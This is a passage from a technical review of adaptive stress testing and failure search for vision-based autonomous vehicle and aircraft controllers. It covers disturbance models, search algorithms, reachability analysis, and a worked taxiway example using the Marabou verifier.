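Fang and colleagues report that every baseline method scored lower when the corruptions changed over time than when they stayed fixed. By contrast, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, applies a single disturbance at one of three strengths in each run. This makes the cause of a failure easier to identify, but it can't reveal failures that depend on a sequence of disturbances.

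The probabilities in the benchmark of Fang and colleagues are less realistic. Its designers chose a 0.8 probability that a corruption continues to the next step, so each corruption lasts five steps on average, but real haze does not turn into snow after five control steps. The corruptions are also only partly consistent over time, because snowflake positions and the direction of motion blur change in every frame. The model's structure is sound, though, and a tester with weather records and camera data could choose better values for it.

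### Sun, cloud and markings on the ground

A tester can also change the simulated world and let the renderer produce the image. Shadows, reflections and distant objects then change together, as they would outdoors, and they stay consistent as the vehicle moves. The probabilities of these changes are also easier to justify, because the date, time and location determine the sun's position, and airports keep records of cloud and visibility.

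Julian and colleagues varied scene parameters in a preliminary check of their taxiing network. They ran 100 simulations in each of four cloud conditions, at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline. These runs left out low sun and markings on the tarmac, so they give little evidence of how the network performs with either.

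Scene parameters suit AST less well than other disturbances because the sun and clouds barely change during a 40-second taxi. The search sets them only once, at the start of each run, so ordinary sampling or a simpler optimizer may work just as well. Markings such as puddles and skid marks suit AST better. A tester could describe each one by its position, size and darkness, and use the search to place a few along the taxiway. The markings would stay fixed on the ground, and the tester could estimate their probabilities from a survey of real taxiways.

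The main limit is what the simulator can render. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* that adding a new condition to a driving simulator takes expertise and development time.

### Simulated rain on a lidar

Delecki and colleagues provide the clearest example of a disturbance model with a computable likelihood, although their sensor was a lidar, not a camera. They used a program called LISA, which takes a lidar scan from a clear day and a rain rate, then removes some points, adds errors to the measured distances and creates false points where raindrops would have reflected the laser. LISA draws these effects at random from distributions based on the physics of light scattering. Delecki and colleagues modified it to accept a random seed and return the log-likelihood of the effects it drew, so a search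 can disturb a whole scan with very few choices.

They tested a perception system on 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. AST and random search each had up to 2,000 tries per scene. The third method, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), is an adversarial attack that uses the detector's internal features to find the lidar points that matter most for recognizing a vehicle, then deletes them. The figures below are for heavy rain of 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, except those for ISO, which does not simulate rain.

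| Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the affected vehicle | Points moved or removed in the whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 51.2% | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| Random search | 25.1% | 0.05% | 3.9% |
| ISO | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% |

AST and random search used the same rain model and the same number of tries, so AST's higher rate of finding failures is good evidence that its search is more effective. AST took longer, averaging 90 minutes per scene against 60 for random search. Its lead was smaller in lighter rain of 5 to 15 millimetres per hour, where it found failures in 31.7% of scenes against 22.1% for random search.

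For both figures, a scene counts as a failure if any of up to 2,000 tries failed, even under random search. The chance that perception fails on a single drive through the same rain could therefore be much lower than 25.1%.

The comparison with ISO shows less about search quality because ISO chose from a different set of disturbances. ISO's 69.1% result shows that deleting chosen points can break this system in more scenes than the rain search did. It doesn't show that rain could do the same, or that AST missed rain failures in the scenes where only ISO succeeded.

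AST's disturbances were smaller than ISO's, as Delecki and colleagues stress, when measured on the affected vehicle, but larger when measured across the whole scan. ISO removed about 200 times as large a share of the vehicle's points as AST did, while AST changed about 37 times as large a share of the scan as ISO did. This is partly because the researchers restricted ISO to points on vehicles to keep its computing time manageable. The vehicle figure also counts only removed points, although rain can do harm by shifting points or adding false ones.

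ISO found no failures when only wrong predictions of a vehicle's path counted as failures. The system has to track a vehicle before it can predict its path, and ISO's deletions made tracking fail first. With lighter rain, AST found prediction failures in 29.3% of scenes and random search found them in 21.9%.

The rain model gives a defensible likelihood for the pattern of lost and false points at a given rain rate. It does not cover how often such rain falls, which can be estimated from local weather records. The reward also treats the steps as independent. This is reasonable for individual drops, but it means the reward does not penalize a jump in the rain rate from 20 to 40 millimetres per hour between scans.

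A tester without a physical model can use the sensor's specification. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) bases its noise model on a sensor requirement. If the sensor meets the requirement, its disturbances are no larger than those tested, so the vehicle should be at least as safe as it was in simulation. This argument holds only if the requirement also limits how long errors persist, because small errors in one direction accumulate in a closed loop.

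For a camera, a comparable model would compute noise from the light level and exposure time, and blur from the vehicle's motion.

### Repainting a simulator's images

Image generators can produce conditions that nobody has built into a simulator, but much of the research on generative testing concerns traffic rather than the appearance of the image. For example, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues trained a generator to produce failures from the positions of vehicles at a four-way intersection (*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). Many of the methods in the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also generate vehicle paths or road layouts.

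Baresi and colleagues changed the camera images while keeping the control loop closed. They used diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, usually following a text description. The Udacity simulator computed the car's motion as usual, while a diffusion model altered each camera image to show, say, a desert or a dust storm before the controller received it. The diffusion model did not affect the physics, and the simulated road had well-defined edges, so it was clear when the car had left the road.

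Three styles of repainting were tried. Instruction-editing changes the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road's pixels and replaces everything else. The third style follows inpainting with a refinement step that blends the road into its new surroundings.

A generator can bend the road or add a junction, and the controller would then steer correctly for a road that isn't there. To catch this, the researchers used a second network to mark the road in the original and repainted images, and discarded any repainted image whose road didn't closely match the original. The check rejected about 48% of the images from instruction-editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and less than 1% from plain inpainting.

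The researchers compared the check with human judgment on 108 image pairs, and at least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of them. The check wrongly accepted three of those 87, which the researchers report as an error rate of 3%. But participants considered only 23 of the 87 pairs invalid, so the check wrongly accepted 13% of the invalid pairs.

The diffusion models were also slow, taking between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, and consecutive frames could look quite different. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the generated images to train a smaller network for each condition and style. Each network transformed an image in about 12 milliseconds and lengthened a test run by only 2%. Its frames should also be more consistent because it learns a single transformation, but the researchers did not measure this separately.

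Baresi and colleagues tested four lane-keeping networks in 27 generated combinations of nine conditions and three styles, for a total of 108 runs. These runs produced 600 failures, mostly lane departures and some collisions. They report that this is 20 times the number found with the simulator's own conditions, for which their tables show 31. The simulator seems to have far fewer than 27 conditions, so the difference per run is smaller than 20-fold.

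The failure totals also depend heavily on the style. Instruction-editing accounts for 411 of the 600 failures, and participants rated its images the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have caused the controllers to make errors. Inpainting with refinement, the most realistic style, produced 92 failures in 36 runs, which is more useful than the overall total for judging how the networks would cope with real deserts and dust storms.

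A second experiment tested InterFuser, a driving system that uses three cameras and a lidar, in ten urban scenarios in the CARLA simulator. InterFuser ran no red lights and hit nothing when given the original images, but it ran red lights 25 times and hit three vehicles when given repainted ones.

The method still lacks the probabilities that AST needs for its disturbances. The nine conditions form a fixed list, and every controller drives in all of them. Baresi and colleagues also left out snow and rain, because a repainted road would look slippery while the simulated tyres kept their normal grip.

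### Learned driving simulators

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a vehicle's sensors will record after each action. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a common design. One part of the network compresses past observations into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarizes the scene. Another part predicts how those numbers change.

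Latent variables look attractive for AST because changing a few of them can alter a whole image in a coherent way. Many image generators also assume that their latent variables follow a normal distribution, which makes a likelihood easy to compute. But this likelihood describes how often the generator produces an image, and that depends on its training data. A generator trained on sunny drives will treat fog as improbable, even at a foggy airport. Consistency requires care too, since choosing new latent values at every step would make the scene jump. (Small generators of this kind can also stand in for the camera in formal proofs.)

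Several companies and research groups now run driving systems inside world models. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), the driving system receives images from several cameras and plans a path, a simulator moves the car along that path, and the world model generates the next images. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), DriveArena works similarly and uses a traffic manager to control the other vehicles.

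Baresi and colleagues argued in 2024 that learned simulators were unsuitable for this kind of test. The recordings used to train these simulators contain few collisions or cars leaving the road, so a generated crash may not follow the laws of physics. *WorldFailBench* (2026) addresses this concern by running the same robot controller from the same starting conditions in a world model and in a conventional simulator or on a real robot, then comparing which failures occur and at what stage. For failure search, whether these failures match matters more than how convincing the images look.

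There is some evidence that a world model can reproduce differences between driving systems. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of the company's driving system in its world model and in real vehicles. The two rankings were similar, with correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late (negative presumably because one test scored safety and the other counted errors). These are the company's own figures, and with only six versions, the true strength of the second correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Even if the rankings agree, a particular failure in the world model might not happen on the road.

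Computing time also limits the search. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports generating four frames per second for a car with seven cameras, using two graphics processors. At that speed, a 20-second drive at ten frames per second takes 50 seconds to generate, and 2,000 such drives take about 28 hours.

A test can search for dangerous scenes first and generate images afterwards. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a simplified copy of a driving system to find these scenes, which takes about 30 hours of GPU time per system. It then renders only the 50 scenes it selects. Further training on these scenes roughly halved the collision rate of two driving systems in closed-loop tests.

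The same study checked whether perception or planning had caused each collision on NeuroNCAP, a benchmark of dangerous traffic situations. For DiffusionDrive, one of the systems, 95.9% of collisions were planning failures, in which the system had detected and tracked the other vehicle but still drove into it. A search over fog, blur or pixel changes would have been a poor way to find those failures.

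## Choosing and running the search algorithm

A taxiing test with only two possible disturbances at each of 40 steps has about a trillion possible sequences. A search algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to decide which sequences to try next. Algorithms differ mainly in how many runs they need and whether they return one failure or many.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to look for ACAS X failures, and Julian and colleagues used it for taxiing. The algorithm stores its runs as a tree. The root is the starting state, each branch is a disturbance, and the node at the end of a branch is the state that follows. For each branch, the algorithm records n, the number of times it has taken that branch, and Q, the average reward from there to the end of the run.

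Each iteration is one simulated run from the starting state:

1. *Widening.* If the algorithm has visited the current node N times and the node has fewer than k × N^α branches, it adds a new branch and takes it. The settings k and α control how fast the tree widens.
2. *Selection.* If the node has enough branches, the algorithm takes the one with the highest score, Q + c × √(ln N / n). The second term is a bonus for branches it has rarely taken, and c sets the size of the bonus. It repeats these two steps at every node it reaches.
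3. *Expansion.* When the run reaches a state that is not in the tree, the algorithm adds a node for it.
4. *Rollout.* From the new node, it finishes the run with a simple default rule, such as drawing disturbances at random from the disturbance model.
5. *Update.* For each branch it took, the algorithm adds 1 to n and changes Q to Q + (q − Q)/n, where q is the reward this run earned from that branch onward. This keeps Q equal to the average.

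The widening rule matters most when the learner chooses among millions of random seeds. Without it, the algorithm would try a new seed on every visit and never learn which early disturbances are worth following up. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, a node gets its fourth branch only on its tenth visit.

The best run often comes from a rollout, which the tree doesn't store. Lee and colleagues therefore save the best sequence separately to replay it. Julian and colleagues saved time by computing a set of rollouts in advance and estimating new ones by interpolation, so the early values are only as good as the nearby stored rollouts.

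This kind of tree search converges to the best sequence given unlimited iterations. A typical test runs only a few thousand, which is too few to guarantee convergence, so the settings can determine which failure the search returns.

### One selection in numbers

In the three-step example from the discussion of the reward, an aircraft fails if it reaches 5 metres from the centreline. Suppose the algorithm is on its ninth visit to the root, with k = 1, α = 0.5 and c = 10. The root is limited to three branches, which it already has, so the algorithm has to select an existing one.

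| First disturbance | Times taken (n) | Average reward (Q) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | −150.3 | 10.5 | −139.8 |
| mild | 4 | −138.7 | 7.4 | −131.3 |
| strong | 2 | −141.0 | 10.5 | −130.5 |

The algorithm selects "strong" because it has tried it half as often as "mild" and its average is only slightly worse. Suppose the next disturbance is also strong. The aircraft fails, the run's reward is −9.2, and the average for "strong" rises from −141.0 to −97.0.

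The most likely failure in this example is "mild, strong", which is nine times as probable as "strong, strong". But with c = 10, the algorithm would practically never return to "mild", because the bonus grows with the square root of a logarithm. That is too slow to close a gap of more than 40 points, and the gap widens as the algorithm repeats the failure it has found. With c = 100, it would try "mild" again within 2,000 visits.

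So c has to suit the size of the rewards. A tester who raises the penalty for safe runs so that failures score best also has to raise c, or the search may stop at the first failure it finds.

### Deep Q-learning and other neural learners

A search tree holds values only for states the algorithm has visited. If the aircraft starts half a metre further left, the tester has to build a new tree. Deep Q-learning replaces the tree with a neural network that takes in any state and estimates Q for each possible disturbance.

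The network learns by comparing its estimates with slightly better informed ones. Suppose it estimates −60 for some disturbance. The simulator takes one step, which gives a reward of −3, and the network's highest estimate for the next state is −50. These add up to −53, so the algorithm adjusts the network to move its estimate from −60 towards −53. The same adjustment also changes the estimates for similar states, so the network can generalize to starting positions it was not trained on. It can also generalize wrongly, because the new estimate relies partly on the network's own estimates.

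Deep Q-learning takes many more simulations than tree search. On the taxiing task, tree search took 1 to 6 hours and deep Q-learning took 24 to 36. Going by those figures, training one network takes as long as 4 to 36 tree searches, so it saves time only if the tester wants failures from many starting positions. Julian and colleagues also found that deep Q-learning coped better than tree search as the number of possible disturbances grew, though they report only one result for each setting.

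Deep Q-learning needs a fixed list of disturbances to choose from. Policy-gradient methods avoid this by using a network that outputs the mean of a normal distribution and drawing each disturbance from that distribution. Koren and colleagues compared a policy-gradient learner with tree search in the crosswalk study. The table shows the number of simulator steps for each method and the reward of the failure it found. A reward closer to zero means a more likely failure.

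| Scenario | Steps, one tree search | Steps, neural learner | Reward, tree search | Reward, neural learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the road | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian further back | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues say that the neural learner needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did. However, they multiplied the tree search figures by 100 to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. Compared with a single tree search run, the learner needed 16% as many steps in one scenario, 6% as many in another, and 43 times as many in the third. Tree search's count also ends at the first rollout that produces a collision, while the learner's covers its whole training.

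The difference in reward is more convincing, but the two methods had different information and control. The neural learner received the pedestrians' positions and speeds, while tree search had only the history of its random seeds. Each seed sets all of a step's random numbers at once, so tree search could not remove the sensor noise without also changing how the pedestrian moved. Even with the noise left out of its score, tree search did worse than the neural learner in every scenario (−71, −15 and −104).

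A trained learner can also overfit to the system it trained on. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* tested a ship's collision-avoidance software by having a learner steer two other ships, choosing up to five waypoints for each. After training, the learner caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When the researchers changed the software to avoid ships by turning left instead of right, the same learner caused only 19 collisions. After further training on both versions, it caused 55.

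A tester who ran only the old learner on the second version could easily have concluded that this version was much safer. Regression testing (checking whether a new version of a system has new faults) should therefore use a retrained learner, or at least a fresh search alongside the old learner.

### When simpler searches are enough

Random sampling draws every disturbance from the disturbance model without using the results of earlier runs. How well it works depends on how rare failures are. Wang and colleagues used it on a simulated car that crosses an intersection with a noisy sensor. About one run in 1,300 ended in a collision when the other car came from the opposite side, compared with one in 690,000 when it came from the same side as the tested car.

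Random sampling is adequate for the first case. For the second, it took 707 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions, and sampling all four directions took three weeks on a computer cluster. The sensor noise was set high enough to produce a countable number of failures, so the collision rate does not apply to a real car. Unlike a guided search, random sampling has the advantage of producing each kind of failure as often as the disturbance model implies.

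Bayesian optimization suits tests in which each run is slow and there are only a few numbers to choose. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcomes of untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests settings that are predicted to come close to failure or whose predictions are very uncertain. This works well for sun angle and cloud cover, which stay constant during a run, but less well for 40 separate disturbances, because modeling how they interact takes far more runs.

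An evolutionary search, like the one in PerturbationDrive, alters or combines promising tests. It needs only one score per run, can handle both numbers and categories, and can run many simulations in parallel. Combining two disturbance sequences is less useful in a closed loop, because replacing the first half of one with the first half of another changes where the vehicle is when the second half begins, and the old disturbances may do no harm there.

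A tester with access to the network's internal values can use a gradient-based attack to find harmful images with very little computation. A single backward pass gives the gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the steering command. Changing every pixel by the allowed amount in the harmful direction gives a strong attack, though not always the strongest, because the gradient describes the network accurately only for small changes.

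The gradient does not show when to attack, and whether the vehicle fails can depend on the order of the pushes. Most driving and flight simulators don't support computing gradients through a whole run. A practical combination is to use the gradient to choose the pixels and AST to choose the size and direction of the push at each step. Julian and colleagues divided the work this way, but used a verification tool instead of the gradient.

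### Reachability on a grid of images

For vehicles with few state variables, a tester can map the failures instead of searching for them one at a time. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) does this for a taxiing aircraft and an indoor robot by computing the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all starting states from which the controller eventually drives the vehicle into a failure.

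Their aircraft was the same type as in the AST study, at the same airport, also with a camera on its right wing. Its state has three numbers: distance from the centreline, distance along the runway, and heading. The method has three stages:

1. Divide each of the three ranges into 101 values, which gives about a million states. Render the camera image at every state and record the command that the controller computes from it.
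2. Give each state a value, which is the closest the aircraft will come to the runway edge if it starts there. At the end of the period, this is just the current distance to the edge. One moment earlier, it is either the current distance or the value of the state that the command leads to, whichever is smaller. Repeat this back to the start of the period.
3. Mark every state with a value of zero or less as a failure.

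(Chakraborty and Bansal solve a differential equation that does the same thing in continuous time.) The saving comes from rendering each image only once and reusing it for the thousands of paths that pass through the same region.

The researchers repeated the calculation with a controller that always knows its exact position, to separate vision failures from unavoidable ones. An aircraft that starts at the runway's edge and points outward will leave the runway however good its vision is. Any additional failures with the camera-based controller come from the network.

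The largest group of additional failures occurred near the runway edges, when the aircraft pointed away from the centreline and the camera saw little of the runway. More of these failures occurred on the right side, because the camera on the right wing has a narrower view of the runway from that side.

Another failure started 110 metres along the runway in the morning. The network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the edge. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied normally. At night, the marking was too dark to cause the mistake, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting point. However, a different failure occurred at night further along the runway, near the left edge, where the centreline was too dim for the network to detect.

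The indoor robot has a five-number state: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Its network looks at a colour image and picks a point to drive to next. On a grid of 24 million states, Chakraborty and Bansal found four kinds of failure:

- The robot clipped table corners and chair legs when it started close to them.
- It tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow.
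- It drove into one particular wall, but picked a sensible path once the researchers had changed the wall's colour.
- It drove into a glass door through which it could see the floor.

The aircraft analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from every grid state would take 67.5 days. That comparison is reasonable for someone who wants to map the whole grid, but finding a single failure takes much less time. Random starting positions produced the runway-marking failure once in 145 runs on average, so at the reported six seconds per run, random search would find it in about 15 minutes.

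Because the map is complete, it shows where failures begin and how the failure regions differ between morning and night, which a handful of random failures would not. It is still an approximation, because grid points are 1.5 metres apart along the runway, and a feature that affects only a shorter stretch could fall between them.

The grid is also the method's main limitation. Analyzing the robot took 6.5 days, six of them for rendering images and running the network. Adding one more variable to the aircraft grid, such as 21 heights of the sun, would increase the running time from 6.5 hours to nearly six days. The method can't handle a controller that stores its last 100 images, because the grid would need a dimension for everything stored. Because the surroundings are fixed, the method lists the starting states that fail but gives no sequence of disturbances and no likelihood. AST is the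 better choice when disturbances can change at every step.

### Starting in a cheap simulator

Photorealistic simulators are slow, and most early runs in a search find no failures. A tester can run the early search in a crude, fast simulator and use the failures found there as starting solutions for the search in the photorealistic one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer applied a method of this kind, called the backward algorithm, to AST in 2021.

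The learner first finds a failure in the fast simulator and saves the whole run. The same disturbances may not cause a failure in the slow simulator, because the vehicle's motion or the images differ slightly. So the learner starts training in the slow simulator from a state just before the failure in the saved run. Once it can reliably cause a failure from there, its starting point moves a few steps earlier, and it trains again. This continues until it can cause a failure from the beginning of the run.

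Working backward from the end of a run splits one hard problem into a series of easier ones. With two possible disturbances per step, a 40-step run has about a trillion possible sequences, but its last five steps have only 32. When the starting point moves back, the learner has already learned the later steps and only has to learn the new ones.

The slow simulator must be able to start from the middle of a run and restore any memory the controller had at that point. For a camera-based controller, the fast simulator also needs a substitute for the images, such as a simple model that returns a typical position error for each location.

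A more serious problem is that the low-fidelity simulator may leave out some causes of failure. If it doesn't model glare, it can't produce failures caused by glare, and the high-fidelity search will start from other failures. Some direct search in the high-fidelity simulator is therefore still worth running.

### Why a search keeps finding the same failure

AST's reward favours the most likely failure. Once a learner has found a high-scoring failure, small variations on it score better than early attempts at a different one, so the learner keeps refining the one it has found. If an aircraft can leave the taxiway on either side, a search may return 50 failures on the left and none on the right.

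In the three-step example, seven sequences end in failure, and their probabilities add up to 0.00208. A perfect optimizer returns "mild, strong" every time. A method that samples failures in proportion to their probability would return that sequence 43% of the time, the same two pushes one step later 39% of the time, and one of the other five sequences the remaining 18% of the time.

The cross-entropy method is a common way to sample failures. It runs a batch of random disturbances, fits a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, to those that came closest to causing failure, draws the next batch from that distribution, and repeats. If failures lie in two separate regions, a single bell curve either covers only one of them or puts most of its samples in the safe region in between.

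In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) replaced the bell curve with a diffusion model that generates sequences of disturbances. The tester can specify how close to failure the resulting run should come.

Training starts with 10,000 runs drawn from the ordinary disturbance model, and the simulator measures how close each one came to failure. The diffusion model learns which disturbances go with which distances from failure. It then generates 10,000 new disturbance sequences for distances between the current threshold and failure. The simulator measures how close these sequences come to failure, and the threshold moves to a distance that the closest 30% or 50% of them reached. This repeats until the threshold is at failure.

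The researchers tried the method on a two-number toy problem and four simulated systems:

| System | Numbers to choose | Failure probability per random run | Random runs used to estimate it | Run budget for diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 million | 50,000 |
| Car at an intersection | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 million | 100,000 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 billion | 100,000 |
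| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 million | 100,000 |

The lunar lander is the most impressive case because random sampling on the same budget of 100,000 runs would very likely find no failures (the expected number is 0.06). The 2 billion reference runs took 520 days of sampling time.

Delecki and colleagues report that the diffusion model's failures resembled the true ones more closely, and covered more of their variety, than those from AST or the cross-entropy method. This is good evidence for diffusion over the cross-entropy method, which has the same goal. It is less informative about AST, which searches for one very likely failure and so scores badly on variety.

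None of these systems used a camera. Even with images of 8 by 16 pixels, a 40-step taxiing run has 5,120 pixel values, more than four times as many as the largest problem in the table. With one number per step, as in the AST study, the run would have 40 values, well within the tested range.

The method also assumes a single starting state. Wang and colleagues removed this restriction for the intersection by giving the diffusion model the two cars' initial positions and speeds as extra input. They trained a separate model for each direction the other car could approach from. For the rarest type of collision, training took about 16 hours on one older graphics card. The model could then generate failures for new starting positions without further training.

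A varied set of failures is usually more useful for finding faults to repair than many copies of the most likely failure. A tester who has only an optimizer can get some of this variety by restarting it from different positions, or by rewarding failures unlike those already found, as Corso and colleagues did with their two-car scenario.

### Comparing searches fairly

Published comparisons often favour the new method in ways that are easy to miss, as with the multiplied step counts in the crosswalk study. A tester who is choosing between searches can avoid most of these problems with a short procedure:

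1. Use the same tested system, starting states, disturbances and definition of failure for every method. If one method can read the simulator's state, either let the others read it too or say that they can't.
2. Give every method the same number of simulator steps. Count the steps used for training, rollouts and adjusting settings. If a method also does heavy computing outside the simulator, report the total time as well.
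3. Include random sampling from the disturbance model on the same budget. A constant disturbance in one direction is another cheap baseline.
4. Repeat every method with different random seeds and report each result, including runs that found nothing.
5. Decide in advance what counts as better. The likelihood of the best failure, the share of runs that find any failure and the number of distinct failures can each favour a different method.

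The ship study illustrates why repetition matters. It compared three learners, each trained for 10 million steps. PPO is a standard policy-gradient method, recurrent PPO adds a memory of earlier observations, and SAC reuses stored experience more heavily. Each score is the percentage of 100 traffic situations that ended in a collision.

| Learner | First run | Average of five runs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
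| Recurrent PPO | 68% | 66.8% | 64–69% |
| PPO | 58% | 65.2% | 58–71% |
| SAC | 54% | 51.8% | 43–57% |

After one run each, PPO with memory seemed ten percentage points better than ordinary PPO. After five runs each, the averages differed by 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs, and ordinary PPO had done better in three of the five pairings. The results support choosing either kind of PPO over SAC for this task. They also suggest that memory makes training more consistent, although five runs is a small sample for judging consistency.

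Repeating runs took a lot of computing time, since a typical run lasted more than five days on 64 processor cores. The study compares the learners only with each other, so it doesn't show how many collisions randomly chosen waypoints would have caused. A 100% collision rate isn't the right standard either, because in at least two of the traffic situations neither of the other ships could have intercepted the tested ship.

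A few runs of each search can reliably show only large differences between them. If one search finds a failure in four runs out of five and another in two out of five, that is only weak evidence that the first is better. With five runs each, two searches that both have a 60% chance of success per run would differ by at least that much in about a third of comparisons.

A baseline also has to replace the part of the method being tested. Julian and colleagues compared their verification tool with 5,000 random changes to each image, which took about the same computing time. This is a fair test of how to choose the pixels. But both versions used tree search to choose the sequence, so the comparison does not show whether tree search was better than picking the size and direction of each push at random. Testing that would require another baseline that still uses the tool to choose the pixels but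 replaces tree search with random choices.

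## Worked example: steering a simulated aircraft off its taxiway

Julian and colleagues were the first to apply AST to a controller that works from camera images. Their search, which used a verification tool to choose the pixel changes, made the network steer an aircraft off the taxiway by changing each pixel by less than 3% of the range from black to white.

### The aircraft, the camera and the network

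The test runs in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with photorealistic scenery. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine utility aircraft, rolls at 5 metres per second along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. (The study calls this strip both a runway and a taxiway.) It has a dashed centreline and thin lines along its edges. A camera on the right wing takes one image per second, and software shrinks each image in four steps:

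1. Crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
2. Resize the rest to 128 by 256 pixels and convert it to grey.
3. Divide it into 128 boxes of 16 by 16 pixels, and replace each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels.
4. Shift all 128 values equally so that their average is 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

The third step preserves thin painted lines. Suppose a line of brightness 0.9 covers 16 of the 256 pixels in a box, and the surrounding tarmac has brightness 0.4. An ordinary average gives 0.43, close to the value for bare tarmac, while the average of the brightest 16 pixels gives 0.9. The fourth step helps the network cope with different lighting. Julian and colleagues also expected it to restrict harmful images, because these would have to keep the same average brightness. However, their published formula for the disturbances limits only the change to each pixel.

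The network consists mainly of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The first layer applies eight filters to each half of the image and produces 16 values, and two more layers produce eight values each. In total, the network has 32 ReLUs and roughly 740 adjustable numbers. The researchers used as few ReLUs as they could without losing accuracy, because a smaller network is faster to verify and may be harder to fool. They merged the control law into the last layer, so the network's only output is a rudder command.

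In the 400 preliminary runs, which used unaltered images, the aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline, pointing up to 20 degrees away from it. After 20 seconds, it was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average, and its heading error was below 2 degrees in every run.

### One number instead of 128

At each time step, the search chooses a limit δ on the change to any pixel, and whether to push the rudder command up or down. Call the small image x, the rudder command f(x) and the change to the image x̃. To push the command up, the test needs the x̃ that maximizes

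f(x + x̃) − f(x), where no pixel changes by more than δ.

To push it down, the test must find the x̃ that minimizes the same quantity. For this, the search uses Marabou, a solver that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. Marabou checks whether any image within δ of this one changes the rudder command by at least ε, and returns either such an image or a guarantee that none exists.

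A solver can give that guarantee because each ReLU has only two modes, active (it passes on its input) and inactive (it outputs zero). Once the mode of every ReLU is known, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether it reaches ε. With 32 ReLUs there are about 4.3 billion combinations of modes, but most are impossible near a given image. For example, if a ReLU's input is 0.5 and no pixel change within δ can shift it by more than 0.2, the ReLU stays active and the solver can ignore its inactive mode.

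*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how a later version of the tool uses this idea. The tool calculates the range of possible inputs to each ReLU and simplifies those with only one possible mode. It then splits the problem into two branches, one where a remaining ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and recalculates the ranges. It discards any branch that leads to a contradiction, and if no branches remain, the answer is no.

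The search considers only the most harmful pattern of each size δ, but this loses very little. The image affects the aircraft only through the rudder command, and the score depends only on δ. Suppose some pattern of size 0.03 changes the command by 0.02. The most harmful pattern of that size changes it by at least as much, and its effect shrinks gradually to zero as δ does, so at some δ no larger than 0.03 the most harmful pattern changes the command by exactly 0.02. That pattern moves the aircraft in the same way as the original one and scores at least as well.

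### Finding the largest change

The test finds the largest possible change to the rudder command by running yes-or-no queries on several values of ε at once and narrowing the range in rounds. Suppose the true value is 0.053, but at the start it is known only to lie between 0 and 0.1. The test runs four queries per round and stops when the range is no wider than 0.003.

| Round | Range at the start | Values of ε tested | Answers |
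|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | yes, yes, no, no |
| 2 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.044, 0.048, 0.052, 0.056 | yes, yes, yes, no |
| 3 | 0.052 to 0.056 | 0.0528, 0.0536, 0.0544, 0.0552 | yes, no, no, no |

After each round, the range runs from the largest "yes" to the smallest "no". After the third round it is 0.0528 to 0.0536, so the test stops and uses the image that Marabou returned for 0.0528. The controller reacts to this image as if its position estimate were wrong by about 3.5 metres. The "no" at 0.0536 guarantees that no pattern within δ changes the command by that much or more, though only for this camera image. If the tester has no upper limit to start from, the test can raise ε until Marabou returns "no".

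Each round of N queries divides the range by N + 1. Julian and colleagues ran ten queries at a time, which would narrow this range enough in two rounds. Halving the range with one query at a time would take six rounds. The parallel version runs 20 queries instead of 6, so it saves time only if the computer can run many at once. Theirs had six cores, which probably reduced the gain. Their tolerance was also 0.003, equivalent to a position error of 20 centimetres.

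Solvers can also look for the largest change directly. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how to modify four categories of verification tool to do this.

### What the search found

The search chose δ and its direction from a short list of evenly spaced values. With two choices, it pushed every image to the limit in one direction or the other. With six choices and a limit of 0.035, it could change each image by 0.007, 0.021 or 0.035 in either direction.

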